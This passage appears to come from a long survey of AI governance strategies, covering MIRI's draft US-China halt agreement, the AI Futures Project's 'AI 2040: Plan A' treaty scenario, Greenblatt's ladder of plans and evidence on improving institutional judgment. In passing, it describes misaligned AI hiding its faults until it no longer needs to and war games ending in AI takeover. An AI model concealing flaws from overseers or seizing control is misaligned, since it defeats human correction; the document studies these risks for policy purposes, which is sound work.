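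Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once, and sketch a path that begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration, including a promise not to strike first with AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would next set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and give notice of large training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them before the full agreement took effect. In the last two stages, the problems that make superintelligence dangerous would be solved and then superintelligence would be built.

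### What MIRI had said governments could do

Nearly every duty in the agreement is something that Yudkowsky or Soares had doubted governments could perform.

| What governments would have to do | What MIRI's leaders had said |
|---|---|
| Take the danger seriously enough to give up a valuable technology | In 2013 Yudkowsky thought officials could grasp asteroids and perhaps engineered viruses, but not misaligned AI |
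| Keep a ban going, possibly for decades | In 2021 he thought a campaign of public fear might gain three months or two years, and might end with officials racing to build AGI first |
| Stop a field of research | In 2022 Soares argued that governments unable to restrict gain-of-function research would not restrict AI |
| Watch the world's AI hardware | In 2022 Yudkowsky asked Critch how anyone would monitor every computer in the world |
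| Use force against a country that refuses | In 2021 he said a handful of major governments could not stop the next builder unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it |
| Recognize when alignment is solved | In 2023 he said the academic system could not tell real alignment work from bogus work |

The agreement directly answers one of these doubts, since officials would not have to watch every computer as long as training still needed thousands of specialized chips. Yudkowsky had always thought a halt would require force, and in the TIME essay he asked governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. The other rows depend on governments being, or becoming, better than MIRI's leaders had thought.

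### Costs and assumptions

Scher and colleagues list several drawbacks of a halt. The world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, secrets might leak through inspections, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea". They accept that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor data centers, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence.

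Scher and colleagues also chose to let existing chips keep running, which shortens the time a country would need to succeed once it decided to cheat. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories, a cheating country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The researchers judged that monitoring made this destruction unnecessary.

Their plan differs from milder ones mainly in its assumptions. They assume nobody will align superintelligence before someone builds it, and that nobody should count on AI to do the alignment research, since an AI good enough to help might be too dangerous to trust. They expect some new technologies, such as biological weapons, to favor attackers however well defenders prepare. They also assume a short pause might not be enough. Someone who rejects the first two assumptions could reasonably prefer the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

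The agreement's focus on training depends on another assumption that is already in doubt. Scher and colleagues judged that in August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem able to do much toward creating superintelligence simply by running. The agreement could therefore concentrate on training, which is much easier to check than what a finished model is working on. They warned that verification would get harder with each year of delay. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien 2026), published a year after the book, described agents that automated hours of programming and an Anthropic model that could hack as well as a nation-state. Stopping new training would leave systems like these running, so an agreement signed now would probably have to monitor what they do.

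### Is the turn consistent?

The obvious objection is that MIRI's old argument and its new plan cannot both be right. The argument that one team had to act with an aligned AI assumed that governments could not enforce a worldwide ban, and the new plan works only if they can.

MIRI replies that it only needs to compare the plans. Bourgon wrote in 2024 that policy efforts would very probably fail, but that every other plan MIRI knew of had a worse chance. *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the new hope as only relative. A person can therefore hold a low opinion of governments throughout and still turn to them when every alternative looks worse. Soares was still pessimistic in October 2026, when he put the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even, according to Gioino (2026) in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

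The reply is correct but incomplete. MIRI did change its estimate of governments, and it said so. But a plan with a small chance of success can also do harm when it fails, and the reply doesn't address Yudkowsky's worry in 2021 that frightened officials would decide to build AGI first.

*Inadequate Equilibria* argues that people often understand a problem and stay stuck anyway, because nobody gains by moving first. Scher and colleagues believe instead that political will would follow if world leaders understood the danger, which makes ignorance the main obstacle. Both accounts can be right only if the threat of extinction changes the incentives. It may, since the committee that set Japan's monetary policy lost nothing by being wrong, whereas a president would die with everyone else. Bourgon says that "nobody wins in a race to be the first to lose control" (Clearer Thinking's *Could an international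 agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026)). Two leaders who both believe this still need a way to check on each other, which is why so much of the agreement is about verification.

### Deciding when the ban ends

The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with MIRI's earlier views. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have had years of success and experts agree that the methods work, with strong controls on misuse and a single monitored project to do the building. This relies on the kind of expert judgment that Yudkowsky distrusts. Bourgon's 2024 update for MIRI had already noted that regulators might struggle to tell when it was safe to proceed. To avoid this problem, Soares proposed making people smarter first, by enhancing human intelligence or copying human minds into computers, because officials could judge success there more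 easily.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably and strong public support. Its signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The statement does not propose chip limits or inspections, so people who would object to the terms of MIRI's draft could still sign it.

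The first condition resembles the expert consensus in MIRI's draft and has the same weakness. The draft has no equivalent of the second condition, so its council could relax the limits whenever the United States and China agreed, without asking anyone else. Wei Dai's objection to a small team gambling with everyone's lives would then apply, in a milder form, to those two governments.

By September 2026 world leaders at the United Nations were calling for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed this but said the situation required practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*). In May Bourgon had suggested a modest first step, in which the United States and China would each stop their companies from openly releasing models with dangerous abilities, such as expert hacking. Either government could check the other's compliance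 by looking at what its companies had published. Bourgon told Clearer Thinking that he did not have an answer for how to get from there to leaders who agree about the danger.

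## AI 2040's Plan A, a treaty designed for its own failure

MIRI's draft agreement is meant to last until experts agree that superintelligence is safe to build, which could take decades. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, doubts that any deal between the United States and China would last that long. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on July 9, describes a treaty that would gain about ten years and do as little harm as possible if it collapsed.

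Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, used to work at OpenAI. His team's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast in which AI either wiped out humanity or left a few people permanently in charge. Its millions of readers included Vice President Vance, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The new scenario is a recommendation, though the team, the AI Futures Project, calls it only "the least bad plan we currently know of" in its announcement, *AI 2040*.

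In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the new president makes a deal with China in 2029. Companies stop training new models for about six months while the two governments set up monitoring. Progress then resumes at a cautious pace until the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts in nearly every profession. Governments hold AI at that level while enormous numbers of these AIs work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal. Even with this slowdown, the economy eventually doubles about once a year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs.

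Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the exercise has America make only good decisions, while every other country pursues its own interests and cheats when that benefits it. The project therefore assumes an adequate American government and explores what deal it could make with rivals who trust nobody. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

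### Four principles

Plan A's first aim is to buy time. Governments would ban what Kokotajlo calls intelligence explosions, the runaway self-improvement that Amodei wants to slow. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that companies will have fully automated their research by the end of 2028. He thinks a few months would not be enough to solve alignment, because a clever misaligned system could hide its faults until it no longer needed to, and because researchers would probably have to stop and start over several times. He doubts that humans alone could solve it even in a decade. He hopes a decade would leave time to build honest, human-level AI researchers, and that a billion of them, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could solve it in a few years.

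The second principle is complete transparency about research. Data centers that train models would publish their activity, including training methods and alignment techniques, while data centers that serve customers would keep conversations private. Kokotajlo thought ordinary auditors would not be enough, though some of his coauthors disagreed. He argued that a company could cheat between an auditor's monthly visits, and that the auditor might mistake the training of a dangerous system for harmless alignment research. Regulators would not need to be unusually good if the records were public, because academics and rival companies could check them too, and rivals have a strong incentive to point out dangers.

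A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post objected to openness because people could use published methods to strengthen models that anyone can already download. Another reported that Romeo Dean, a coauthor, had accepted a related point. Researchers enjoy the credit that publishing brings, so transparency may not discourage them from inventing new methods, and most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

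The third principle is to spread AI widely, so that no company or government is the only one with a superhuman workforce. Kokotajlo expects this to follow from the first two, since rivals can catch up with a leader that publishes its methods and is not accelerating. Plan A has no global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, watch other countries' companies, and complain, bargain or threaten when something alarmed it.

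### Data centers that a rival can destroy

These three principles could leave the world in more danger than before if the deal collapsed, because companies would have kept building data centers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, it grows more than a hundredfold in four years. Kokotajlo guesses that if the deal began when companies were one year away from superintelligence and collapsed four years later, they might then need only a month to reach it.

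Plan A's fourth principle is to make progress reversible. If the deal fails, each country should lose the data centers it built under the deal and return to roughly the computing power it started with. The United States and China must therefore each be able to destroy the other's new data centers.

One method is a kill switch. Each new American chip would regularly need a code from China to keep working, and each new Chinese chip would need one from the United States. Either government could shut down the other's chips by withholding the code, without hurting anyone. But engineers might have hidden a way around the switch.

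The other method is crude but hard to cheat. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize the other's sites, and the staff would probably wreck the chips to prevent their capture. Kokotajlo thinks this is much less likely to start a world war than missile strikes on data centers in Northern Virginia. He recommends using both methods. This is the old idea of melting the world's AI chips, except that both sides agree to it in advance and only the new chips are at risk.

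The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction, but the comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has criticized the plan, noted that a country under nuclear attack has little left to lose by striking back, whereas a country that destroys its rival's data centers can expect to lose its own and much of its economy. It might therefore tolerate the cheating.

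Destroying a rival's data centers is worthwhile for a country only if *p* × *H* is greater than *L*, where *L* is the loss of its own new data centers, *H* is the harm it would suffer if the rival's project went badly, and *p* is the chance of that harm. If *H* is ten times *L*, the country should act once *p* passes 10%. If its economy later depends on AI so heavily that *L* grows fourfold, it should wait until *p* passes 40%. The figures are invented, but they show that the longer the deal succeeds, the more dangerous a project has to look before anyone would stop it.

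Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge and thinks it should be, because if it were low, governments would threaten each other's data centers over tariffs. He also concedes that a dangerous project might get through. An American president, encouraged by real progress in alignment, might let companies begin an intelligence explosion. Other governments, fairly sure it would end well, might not dare to ruin their own economies to stop it. Kokotajlo considers even this better than the present course, because everyone would have had years to examine the safety arguments.

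Davidson would instead stop the construction of new data centers and let methods improve. If that deal collapsed, companies would still need years to build the hardware. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative. He prefers his own version because governments can destroy a chip but cannot uninvent a method, and because he thinks new methods are more likely to break alignment techniques than larger numbers of familiar systems. A safe design might also need ten times as much computing power as an unsafe one.

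### The hidden one percent

Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI sits in large data centers that governments could declare. Alexander reports that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Developing the monitoring equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and installing it would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data center.

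The AI Futures Project assumes that China would hide the rest and put it to the most dangerous use it could. In one version, the Communist Party builds a secret data center beneath a hydroelectric power station. Alexander says such an effort would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that it would stay hidden and move fast enough to win. A reader replied that China would gain even if its secret effort failed, because the deal would slow America. But the deal would slow China too, and the AI Futures Project counts it as a reason for China to sign that an enforced tie appeals to the side that is behind.

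Kokotajlo also makes an argument that does not depend on exact figures. If a secret project with 1% of the chips could reach superintelligence in two years, today's companies could do it in a few months, which would make the present race even more dangerous than most people think. If progress instead needs a lot of computing power, the secret project would be too small to matter for years.

Smuggling could still spoil the negotiations. If the Chinese government doesn't know where smuggled chips have gone, it cannot prove that it has declared them all, even if it wants a deal. Kokotajlo therefore favors either properly enforcing US chip export controls or repealing them.

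### A ladder of plans

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research and a coauthor of the scenario, had already ranked plans by how much political will they need. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), each plan after A needs less political will than the one before it and leaves less time for safety work. *AI 2040* uses the same letters for similar plans.

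| Plan | Whose support it needs, according to Greenblatt | Time for safety work | What happens in *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Several governments, which make a strong international deal | About 10 years | The United States and China slow down together and check on each other |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1–3 years | The United States uses up some of its lead on safety and tries to hold China back, perhaps by sabotage |
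| C | The leading company, which spends its own lead on safety | 2–9 months | The United States regulates only as much as it can without falling behind China |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little support and limited computing power | Whatever the race allows | Companies race at full speed |

Greenblatt treats doubt about institutions more flexibly than Yudkowsky did in 2013, when that doubt led him straight to relying on a single careful team. Greenblatt proposes a different plan for each degree of doubt, so someone unsure how governments will behave can prepare for several outcomes at once. A researcher can develop safety methods for a lead of a few months while a diplomat works on a treaty.

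However, Kokotajlo thinks Plan A would most likely fail because regulators mistakenly approved a dangerous system as safe, probably in the early years, when they had the least experience. Even a government with the political will to be careful could lack the competence to avoid that mistake, as the clumsy handling of Anthropic's Fable suggests.

The plans also interfere with one another. If the United States prepares to sabotage Chinese AI in case talks fail, China has another reason to distrust the talks. In the scenario's accounts of Plans B, C and D, Washington tries to negotiate but won't let China verify American compliance, and China leaves the talks.

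### One government on its own

Plan B is the single-state option, and people argued for versions of it before Greenblatt ranked it. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting that the US government would be running some form of national AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no startup could protect AGI from Chinese spies, and that superintelligence would decide military power, so a democracy had to build it first. He also argued that a large lead would be safer, because a country needed to be a year or two ahead, not just a month or two, to slow down at the most dangerous moment. He thought that once America was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for giving up the race.

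That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warned that the United States relies on Chinese manufacturers for key data center components, many of which could be compromised, and that its AI supply chain is highly exposed to espionage and sabotage.

A national project is a unilateral strategy, but it requires one government to keep secrets, recognize good safety work and stop when it should. It suits people who trust the US government and distrust treaties.

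Kokotajlo's objections are mostly about power. If only one country has superintelligence, he says, a nuclear-armed rival such as Russia may fear that its weapons will soon be useless and act while they still work. Inside the United States, whoever commanded the AI could become a dictator. He also assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated American AI companies, in which case the American lead is smaller than it looks.

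One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the scenario left out the most likely outcome, that a government that believes AI is this dangerous would take over the companies. The reader doubted that the US government could both make a deal with China and leave superintelligence in private hands. This is a gap in the scenario, because Plan A spreads AI among many companies partly to stop any president or chief executive from controlling all of it, and a frightened president may want that control.

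### A decade or much longer

The scenario also describes Plan S, for "shut it all down", under which companies could keep running existing models and build data centers to serve them, but nobody could train new ones. The project takes Plan S seriously but doesn't recommend it, mainly because it expects the agreement to break. Alexander's examples are New START, the nuclear arms treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. He concludes that governments have to get what they want out of a deal within a decade or two.

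If a deal has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years, a 28% chance of lasting 25 and an 8% chance of lasting 50. With a 2% chance each year, the figures are 82%, 60% and 36%. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. Alexander's examples are treaties that failed, while the Montreal Protocol has lasted for almost forty years, though its members had much less to gain by cheating.

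The project has run about a hundred war games, in which people play the governments and companies. Roughly ten began with both countries wanting something like Plan A, and those went much better on average, although the players were partly testing the project's own assumptions. About two of the ten went wrong in much the same way. Governments kept cutting the computing power available for AI without being able to see how companies used it, and alignment research made little progress. A new administration then lifted the limits, companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over.

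Supporters of a longer halt have an answer to this. One commenter on the launch post proposed destroying a large share of existing chips and the means of making more, a step that MIRI's researchers had judged unnecessary. Rebuilding would take 10–20 years, which would leave time to revive a collapsed deal. The commenter also thought that a century might make the world safer, as it has for France and Germany. One of the scenario's authors replied that this was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter more if nobody else had any. The commenter answered that chips probably wear out after about five years and that spies would probably find the project.

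The same commenter imagined how regulators would cope with Plan A. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new technique, and academics write to the American regulator to say that the company's model has somehow become smarter. The regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry about how an ocean data center would affect fish. By the time it has arranged a conversation with India, three other companies have copied the technique. The commenter trusted governments far more to control physical objects, such as factories and machines, than to judge ideas, and this view of their adequacy favors Plan S. Kokotajlo would presumably reply that rival companies would read the published records too, but those companies would also have a motive to complain about harmless things.

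According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Nate Soares of MIRI called the scenario the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen. But Soares doubted Plan A would work, because he expected humans and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thought trying it might produce evidence frightening enough to move leaders to Plan S. Kokotajlo would switch to something like Plan S if he became convinced that deals could stay stable for decades.

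Others want a long halt so that people can first make themselves smarter, as Soares has suggested. One of the scenario's authors doubted that this would help soon, because raising everyone's intelligence substantially would take at least about 40 years and many of the people now racing to build superintelligence are already very clever.

### "Pure fantasy"

Most of the objections Mowshowitz collected are political. Bryce Nyeggen called the plan "pure fantasy" for glossing over US-China relations. Kyle Corbitt could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centers, placed there because Canada is a soft target for the United States. Kokotajlo would offer the sites to another country, since hosting them would bring money and influence. A commenter known as Yishan thought China would accept equality in AI but not a deal that locked in American superiority, but the scenario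 keeps America ahead in computing power throughout. Mowshowitz admitted that if Yishan is right, there may be no deal both governments would sign.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario treats the United States as if a president could command it. Private companies own the laboratories and data centers, Congress controls laws and spending, and courts rule on property. He adds that AI might strengthen the Communist Party's hold on China. A reader of Astral Codex Ten noted that only Nixon could have opened relations with China, and asked who could put this deal together.

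Kokotajlo agrees that the plan is unlikely, but thinks crises change what is possible. The Soviet Union went from enemy to ally once Hitler invaded it, and the Trump administration went from denouncing the licensing of AI to taking a leading model off the market. These examples only partly support him, because a government can reverse itself in a week, but Plan A needs consistent American policy through the elections of 2032 and 2036.

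*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is only half a deal, because it describes in detail how governments would see each other's chips and how they could destroy those chips, but includes almost nothing about how they would decide what to allow. Kokotajlo left this open on purpose. He expects countries to argue case by case at first and hopes that more formal procedures will follow.

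The writer Ramez Naam called the proposals a recipe for authoritarianism that violates at least the spirit of the constitutional protections for speech and against searches. Kokotajlo answers that Plan A makes dictatorship less likely, because it keeps several companies at a similar level and exposes the values they train into their models. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought both camps were reasoning well from opposite forecasts. He would side with the critics if AI is an ordinary technology, but if superintelligence is coming around 2030, he considers the plan naive and every alternative more so. He suggested that the two sides agree now on events, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make both more open to a pause. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that anyone would honor the agreement, since people have already crossed many supposed red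 lines.

Another commenter on the launch post thought Plan A was too mild, because researchers might discover a way to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware and Plan A would publish it. The commenter wanted severe penalties for spreading such knowledge, like those for nuclear secrets, and wanted Chinese officials to work in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. One of the authors replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, but was open to the idea if enough political will appeared. Another participant asked why the deal would hold once both governments had the method and could each run it secretly. The commenter admitted that this would still be very bad news and said the aim was to delay it.

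The criticism that most changed Kokotajlo's mind came from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had helped improve the plan. Ngo thought the scenario relied too heavily on a race with China, when domestic concerns might shape each country's policy more. Kokotajlo now wishes the story had begun with the United States regulating its own companies and then asking China to do the same. He would first require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research, which may now take about half. He guesses this would slow progress by 25–50%. He thinks China would catch up only a little, because so much of its progress comes from copying American work. This first step would need only one willing government, and officials could enforce it with rough checks on what each data center was doing.

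## Programmes to make institutions more competent in general

Kokotajlo thinks Plan A would most likely fail because an inexperienced regulator approved a dangerous system. That could happen under any strategy that relies on governments. Some people therefore want to improve institutions' judgment in general, hoping this would help them handle AI better too.

Holden Karnofsky argued for something like this on January 16, 2014, three months after he had questioned MIRI about its strategy. In the full transcript, *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), he draws a curve of living standards and human control over the environment that stays flat for most of history and rises sharply after the Industrial Revolution. He thought it very important to keep the curve rising. In his view, humanity had got this far mostly because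 people did things that were good in themselves, while attempts to picture the distant future and plan for it had a very poor record.

He also thought that "you can make humanity smarter by making it wealthier and happier", because prosperity frees people to work on odd problems. In his own case, Harvard had admitted him on his grades and test scores, and a few years at a hedge fund had left him secure enough to start GiveWell. He believed he would have been far less likely to do anything like it twenty years earlier. He said that MIRI also owed its existence to economic growth, and that Bill Gates might have been working on preventing global catastrophes if Africa's health problems had not existed.

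Yudkowsky was not sure that the world had become better at handling strange emergencies. He guessed that President Obama would never read a modern equivalent of Szilárd's warning to Roosevelt. He said that countries that were already rich still seemed to be neglecting the danger from AI. He granted that a richer society should cope better, all else being equal, but he wanted evidence that it did.

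Yet Yudkowsky backed a general program of his own, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches people to reason better. According to MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), he divided his efforts between MIRI and CFAR, which he called a "generalized weird emergencies handler". He expected the future to depend on events that nobody had planned for, and he wanted people with the right skills to be around when they happened. He hoped to make humanity more capable by training a few people, whereas Karnofsky hoped to do so by making a great many people better off.

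### Broad and targeted efforts

The philosopher Nick Beckstead argues in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013) that the general path our descendants follow over millions of years or more matters most. He distinguishes broad from targeted attempts to shape that path, and these have become the usual terms for this kind of choice. Broad attempts "focus on unforeseeable benefits from ripple effects" (quoted in the EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*), while targeted ones aim at more specific effects. In his July 2013 talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, he asked whether to work on particular pivotal challenges or on humanity's capacity to deal with whatever comes. Limiting AI chips is a targeted effort, while teaching officials to weigh evidence is a broad one that would be useful even if AI turned out to be harmless.

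Broad efforts usually help through a long chain of causes, but there may be many such chains. Suppose a targeted project needs two things to go right, each with a 50% chance, so that it succeeds 25% of the time. A broad improvement might need five things to go right, each with a 60% chance, so that any one chain works only about 8% of the time. If the improvement has ten independent chains, at least one of them works about 55% of the time, and the broad effort is the better choice. If it has only three, at least one works about 22% of the time, which is slightly worse than the targeted project.

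The calculation leaves out time. A chain of five steps is also likely to take longer than a chain of two, which matters a great deal if the acute risk period is about to begin. A broad programme can therefore reduce AI risk only if people can raise general competence on purpose, the gains carry over to AI, and they come soon enough.

### Can people learn to judge better?

The best evidence that institutions can become more competent comes from a forecasting contest that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions about world events, most of them between a month and a year away. One question was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. The organizers chose questions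 on which a reasonable forecaster would give a probability between 10% and 90%, so nobody could do well just by answering easy ones.

They marked the answers with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives "yes" a probability *p* scores 2(1 − *p*)² if the answer is yes and 2*p*² if it is no. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.5 every time. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, so forecasters do best on average by reporting exactly what they believe.

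The Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran with thousands of volunteers, won IARPA's forecasting tournament. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), it beat the simple average of the crowd by training people to avoid common reasoning errors, having them work in teams and prediction markets, moving the best performers into elite groups of "superforecasters", and combining the forecasts with better formulas. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said the project beat IARPA's fourth-year target in its first year. He thought the other teams had the right research expertise but did worse because they were mismanaged. Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015) reported that about an hour of training made people roughly 10% more accurate over the year.

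This is much better evidence than most programmes of institutional reform can offer, because there was a control group and the answers were checked against what happened. But it concerns volunteers answering clear questions about the next few months. An official deciding whether to license AI developers faces vague questions about the next ten years, and may work for a minister who favours a particular answer.

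### From better forecasts to better decisions

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, made the general case for this work in a 2017 profile by Jess Whittlestone. Governments and other powerful institutions often base complex, high-stakes decisions on the judgment of a handful of people. That judgment has known flaws, which systematic methods such as forecasting can reduce. Because the same institutions deal with pandemics, wars and new technologies, improving their decisions would help with almost every other problem.

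The Effective Institutions Project, which grew out of the same community, has tried to rank the world's institutions by how much good it would do to improve them, and bodies such as the White House rank high. Targeting the highest-ranked institutions makes the program narrower but probably more useful for AI, since only a few governments and companies matter much to how AI turns out.

A forecast improves a decision only if somebody acts on it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that it is hard to get politicians to take forecasts seriously. *Inadequate Equilibria* suggests one reason for this. Better forecasts help a decision-maker who cannot find out what is true, but they do little for one who gains nothing by being right, like the committee that ran Japan's monetary policy. Public accuracy scores could change that incentive a little, since an official with a published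 record would have something to lose by being wrong, but few officials would volunteer to be scored.

Muehlhauser suggested prediction markets, in which people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts. Yudkowsky pointed out that such a market cannot pay the winners if the world ends, so nobody has a financial reason to bet that it will.

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research nonprofit Forethought, proposes a newer approach: speeding up the AI applications that would help humanity survive more powerful AI. Some of these improve judgment, for example by forecasting or checking arguments. Others help parties negotiate and verify agreements, or address a particular danger directly. Since AI is advancing anyway, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope to change the order in which its uses arrive.

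One of these tools already works. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the best systems were about as accurate as the superforecasters on its standard set of questions. For one of them, Cassi AI, the test gave a *p*-value of 0.41, which means that a system exactly as good as the superforecasters would show a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and now thought they were close. AI agents held five of the top ten places in a major forecasting competition that August. (He works with a company that makes one.)

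This makes good forecasts much cheaper. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, whereas an official could get an answer from an AI almost at once. But officials mostly need conditional forecasts, which compare what will happen if they adopt a policy with what will happen if they don't. AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander consulted thought the models had since improved but were still behind the top superforecasters.

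Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead people about a policy's effects. A forecast that accidents will be more common in countries that license AI developers could be correct even though licensing prevents accidents, if governments tend to introduce it after things have started to go wrong. Researchers at the institute are studying this problem with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, because they can load a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which is impossible with a real country.

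### The pandemic as a test of general competence

In 2014 Yudkowsky asked for evidence that richer and better-organized societies cope better with unusual emergencies. The COVID-19 pandemic provided some, because researchers had scored nearly every country's readiness for a pandemic just before it began. The best-known score, the Global Health Security Index, rates countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, their health systems, their compliance with international norms, and wider conditions such as political stability.

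At first, preparedness scores did a poor job of predicting how countries would fare against COVID-19. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a study in the *Lancet*, compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They adjusted infection rates for income, altitude, population density and seasonal conditions, and death rates among the infected for age and other health risks. They then tested for links with 12 measures of preparedness, seven of health-care capacity and ten social and political conditions. Neither higher preparedness scores nor greater hospital capacity was associated with better outcomes. A measure of government effectiveness was not linked to the share of infected people who died.

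Countries where people trusted their government, and especially one another, had fewer infections, as did countries with less corruption. If trust caused the difference, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections worldwide by about 13%, and doing the same for trust in other people would have cut them by about 40%. But trust may well not be the cause, since trusting countries differ from others in many ways, and about 60% of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

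Later studies were more favourable to the index. The countries with the highest scores tend to have older populations, and old people are much more likely to die of COVID-19. These countries also keep better records. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) found that countries with more effective governments had more complete data, so a raw comparison of reported infections and deaths makes them look worse than they are. *The Global Health Security Index* (2022) found that, among EU countries and Britain, the correlation between scores and outcomes reversed between early 2020 and July 2021.

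Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both age and missing records. They counted excess deaths, the deaths above the number expected in normal times, so that failing to test for the virus would not lower a country's count. They then divided excess deaths by the number of people who would have died if every age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. A country with 50,000 excess deaths, where American rates would have produced 25,000, has a ratio of 2. Across 183 countries, the correlation between the preparedness score and deaths was slightly positive before the adjustment for age (0.11) and clearly negative after it (−0.39). With income held constant, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

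The details are more interesting for the question of general competence.

| What the index measured | Correlation with age-adjusted excess deaths |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Public confidence in government | −0.37 |
| Having an emergency plan | −0.23 |
| Having rehearsed the plan | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 |

A correlation of −0.60 accounts for about 36% of the variation between countries, and one of −0.12 for about 1%. General competence was a far better predictor than preparation for this particular emergency. If the same held for AI, an effective government with no AI plan would probably do better than a weak one with a detailed plan.

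These findings warrant caution. The result disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths. Some of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps publish the index, according to the GHS Index website. The correlations in the table also do not adjust for income, and most effective governments are in rich countries.

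Income matters a lot. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Across all 59, countries with higher index scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When the researchers compared advanced and emerging economies only within their own groups, the link weakened and was no longer statistically significant in most years. They concluded that the score mostly reflects a country's broader strength. Within the index, early detection of outbreaks and the wider political and social conditions mattered most.

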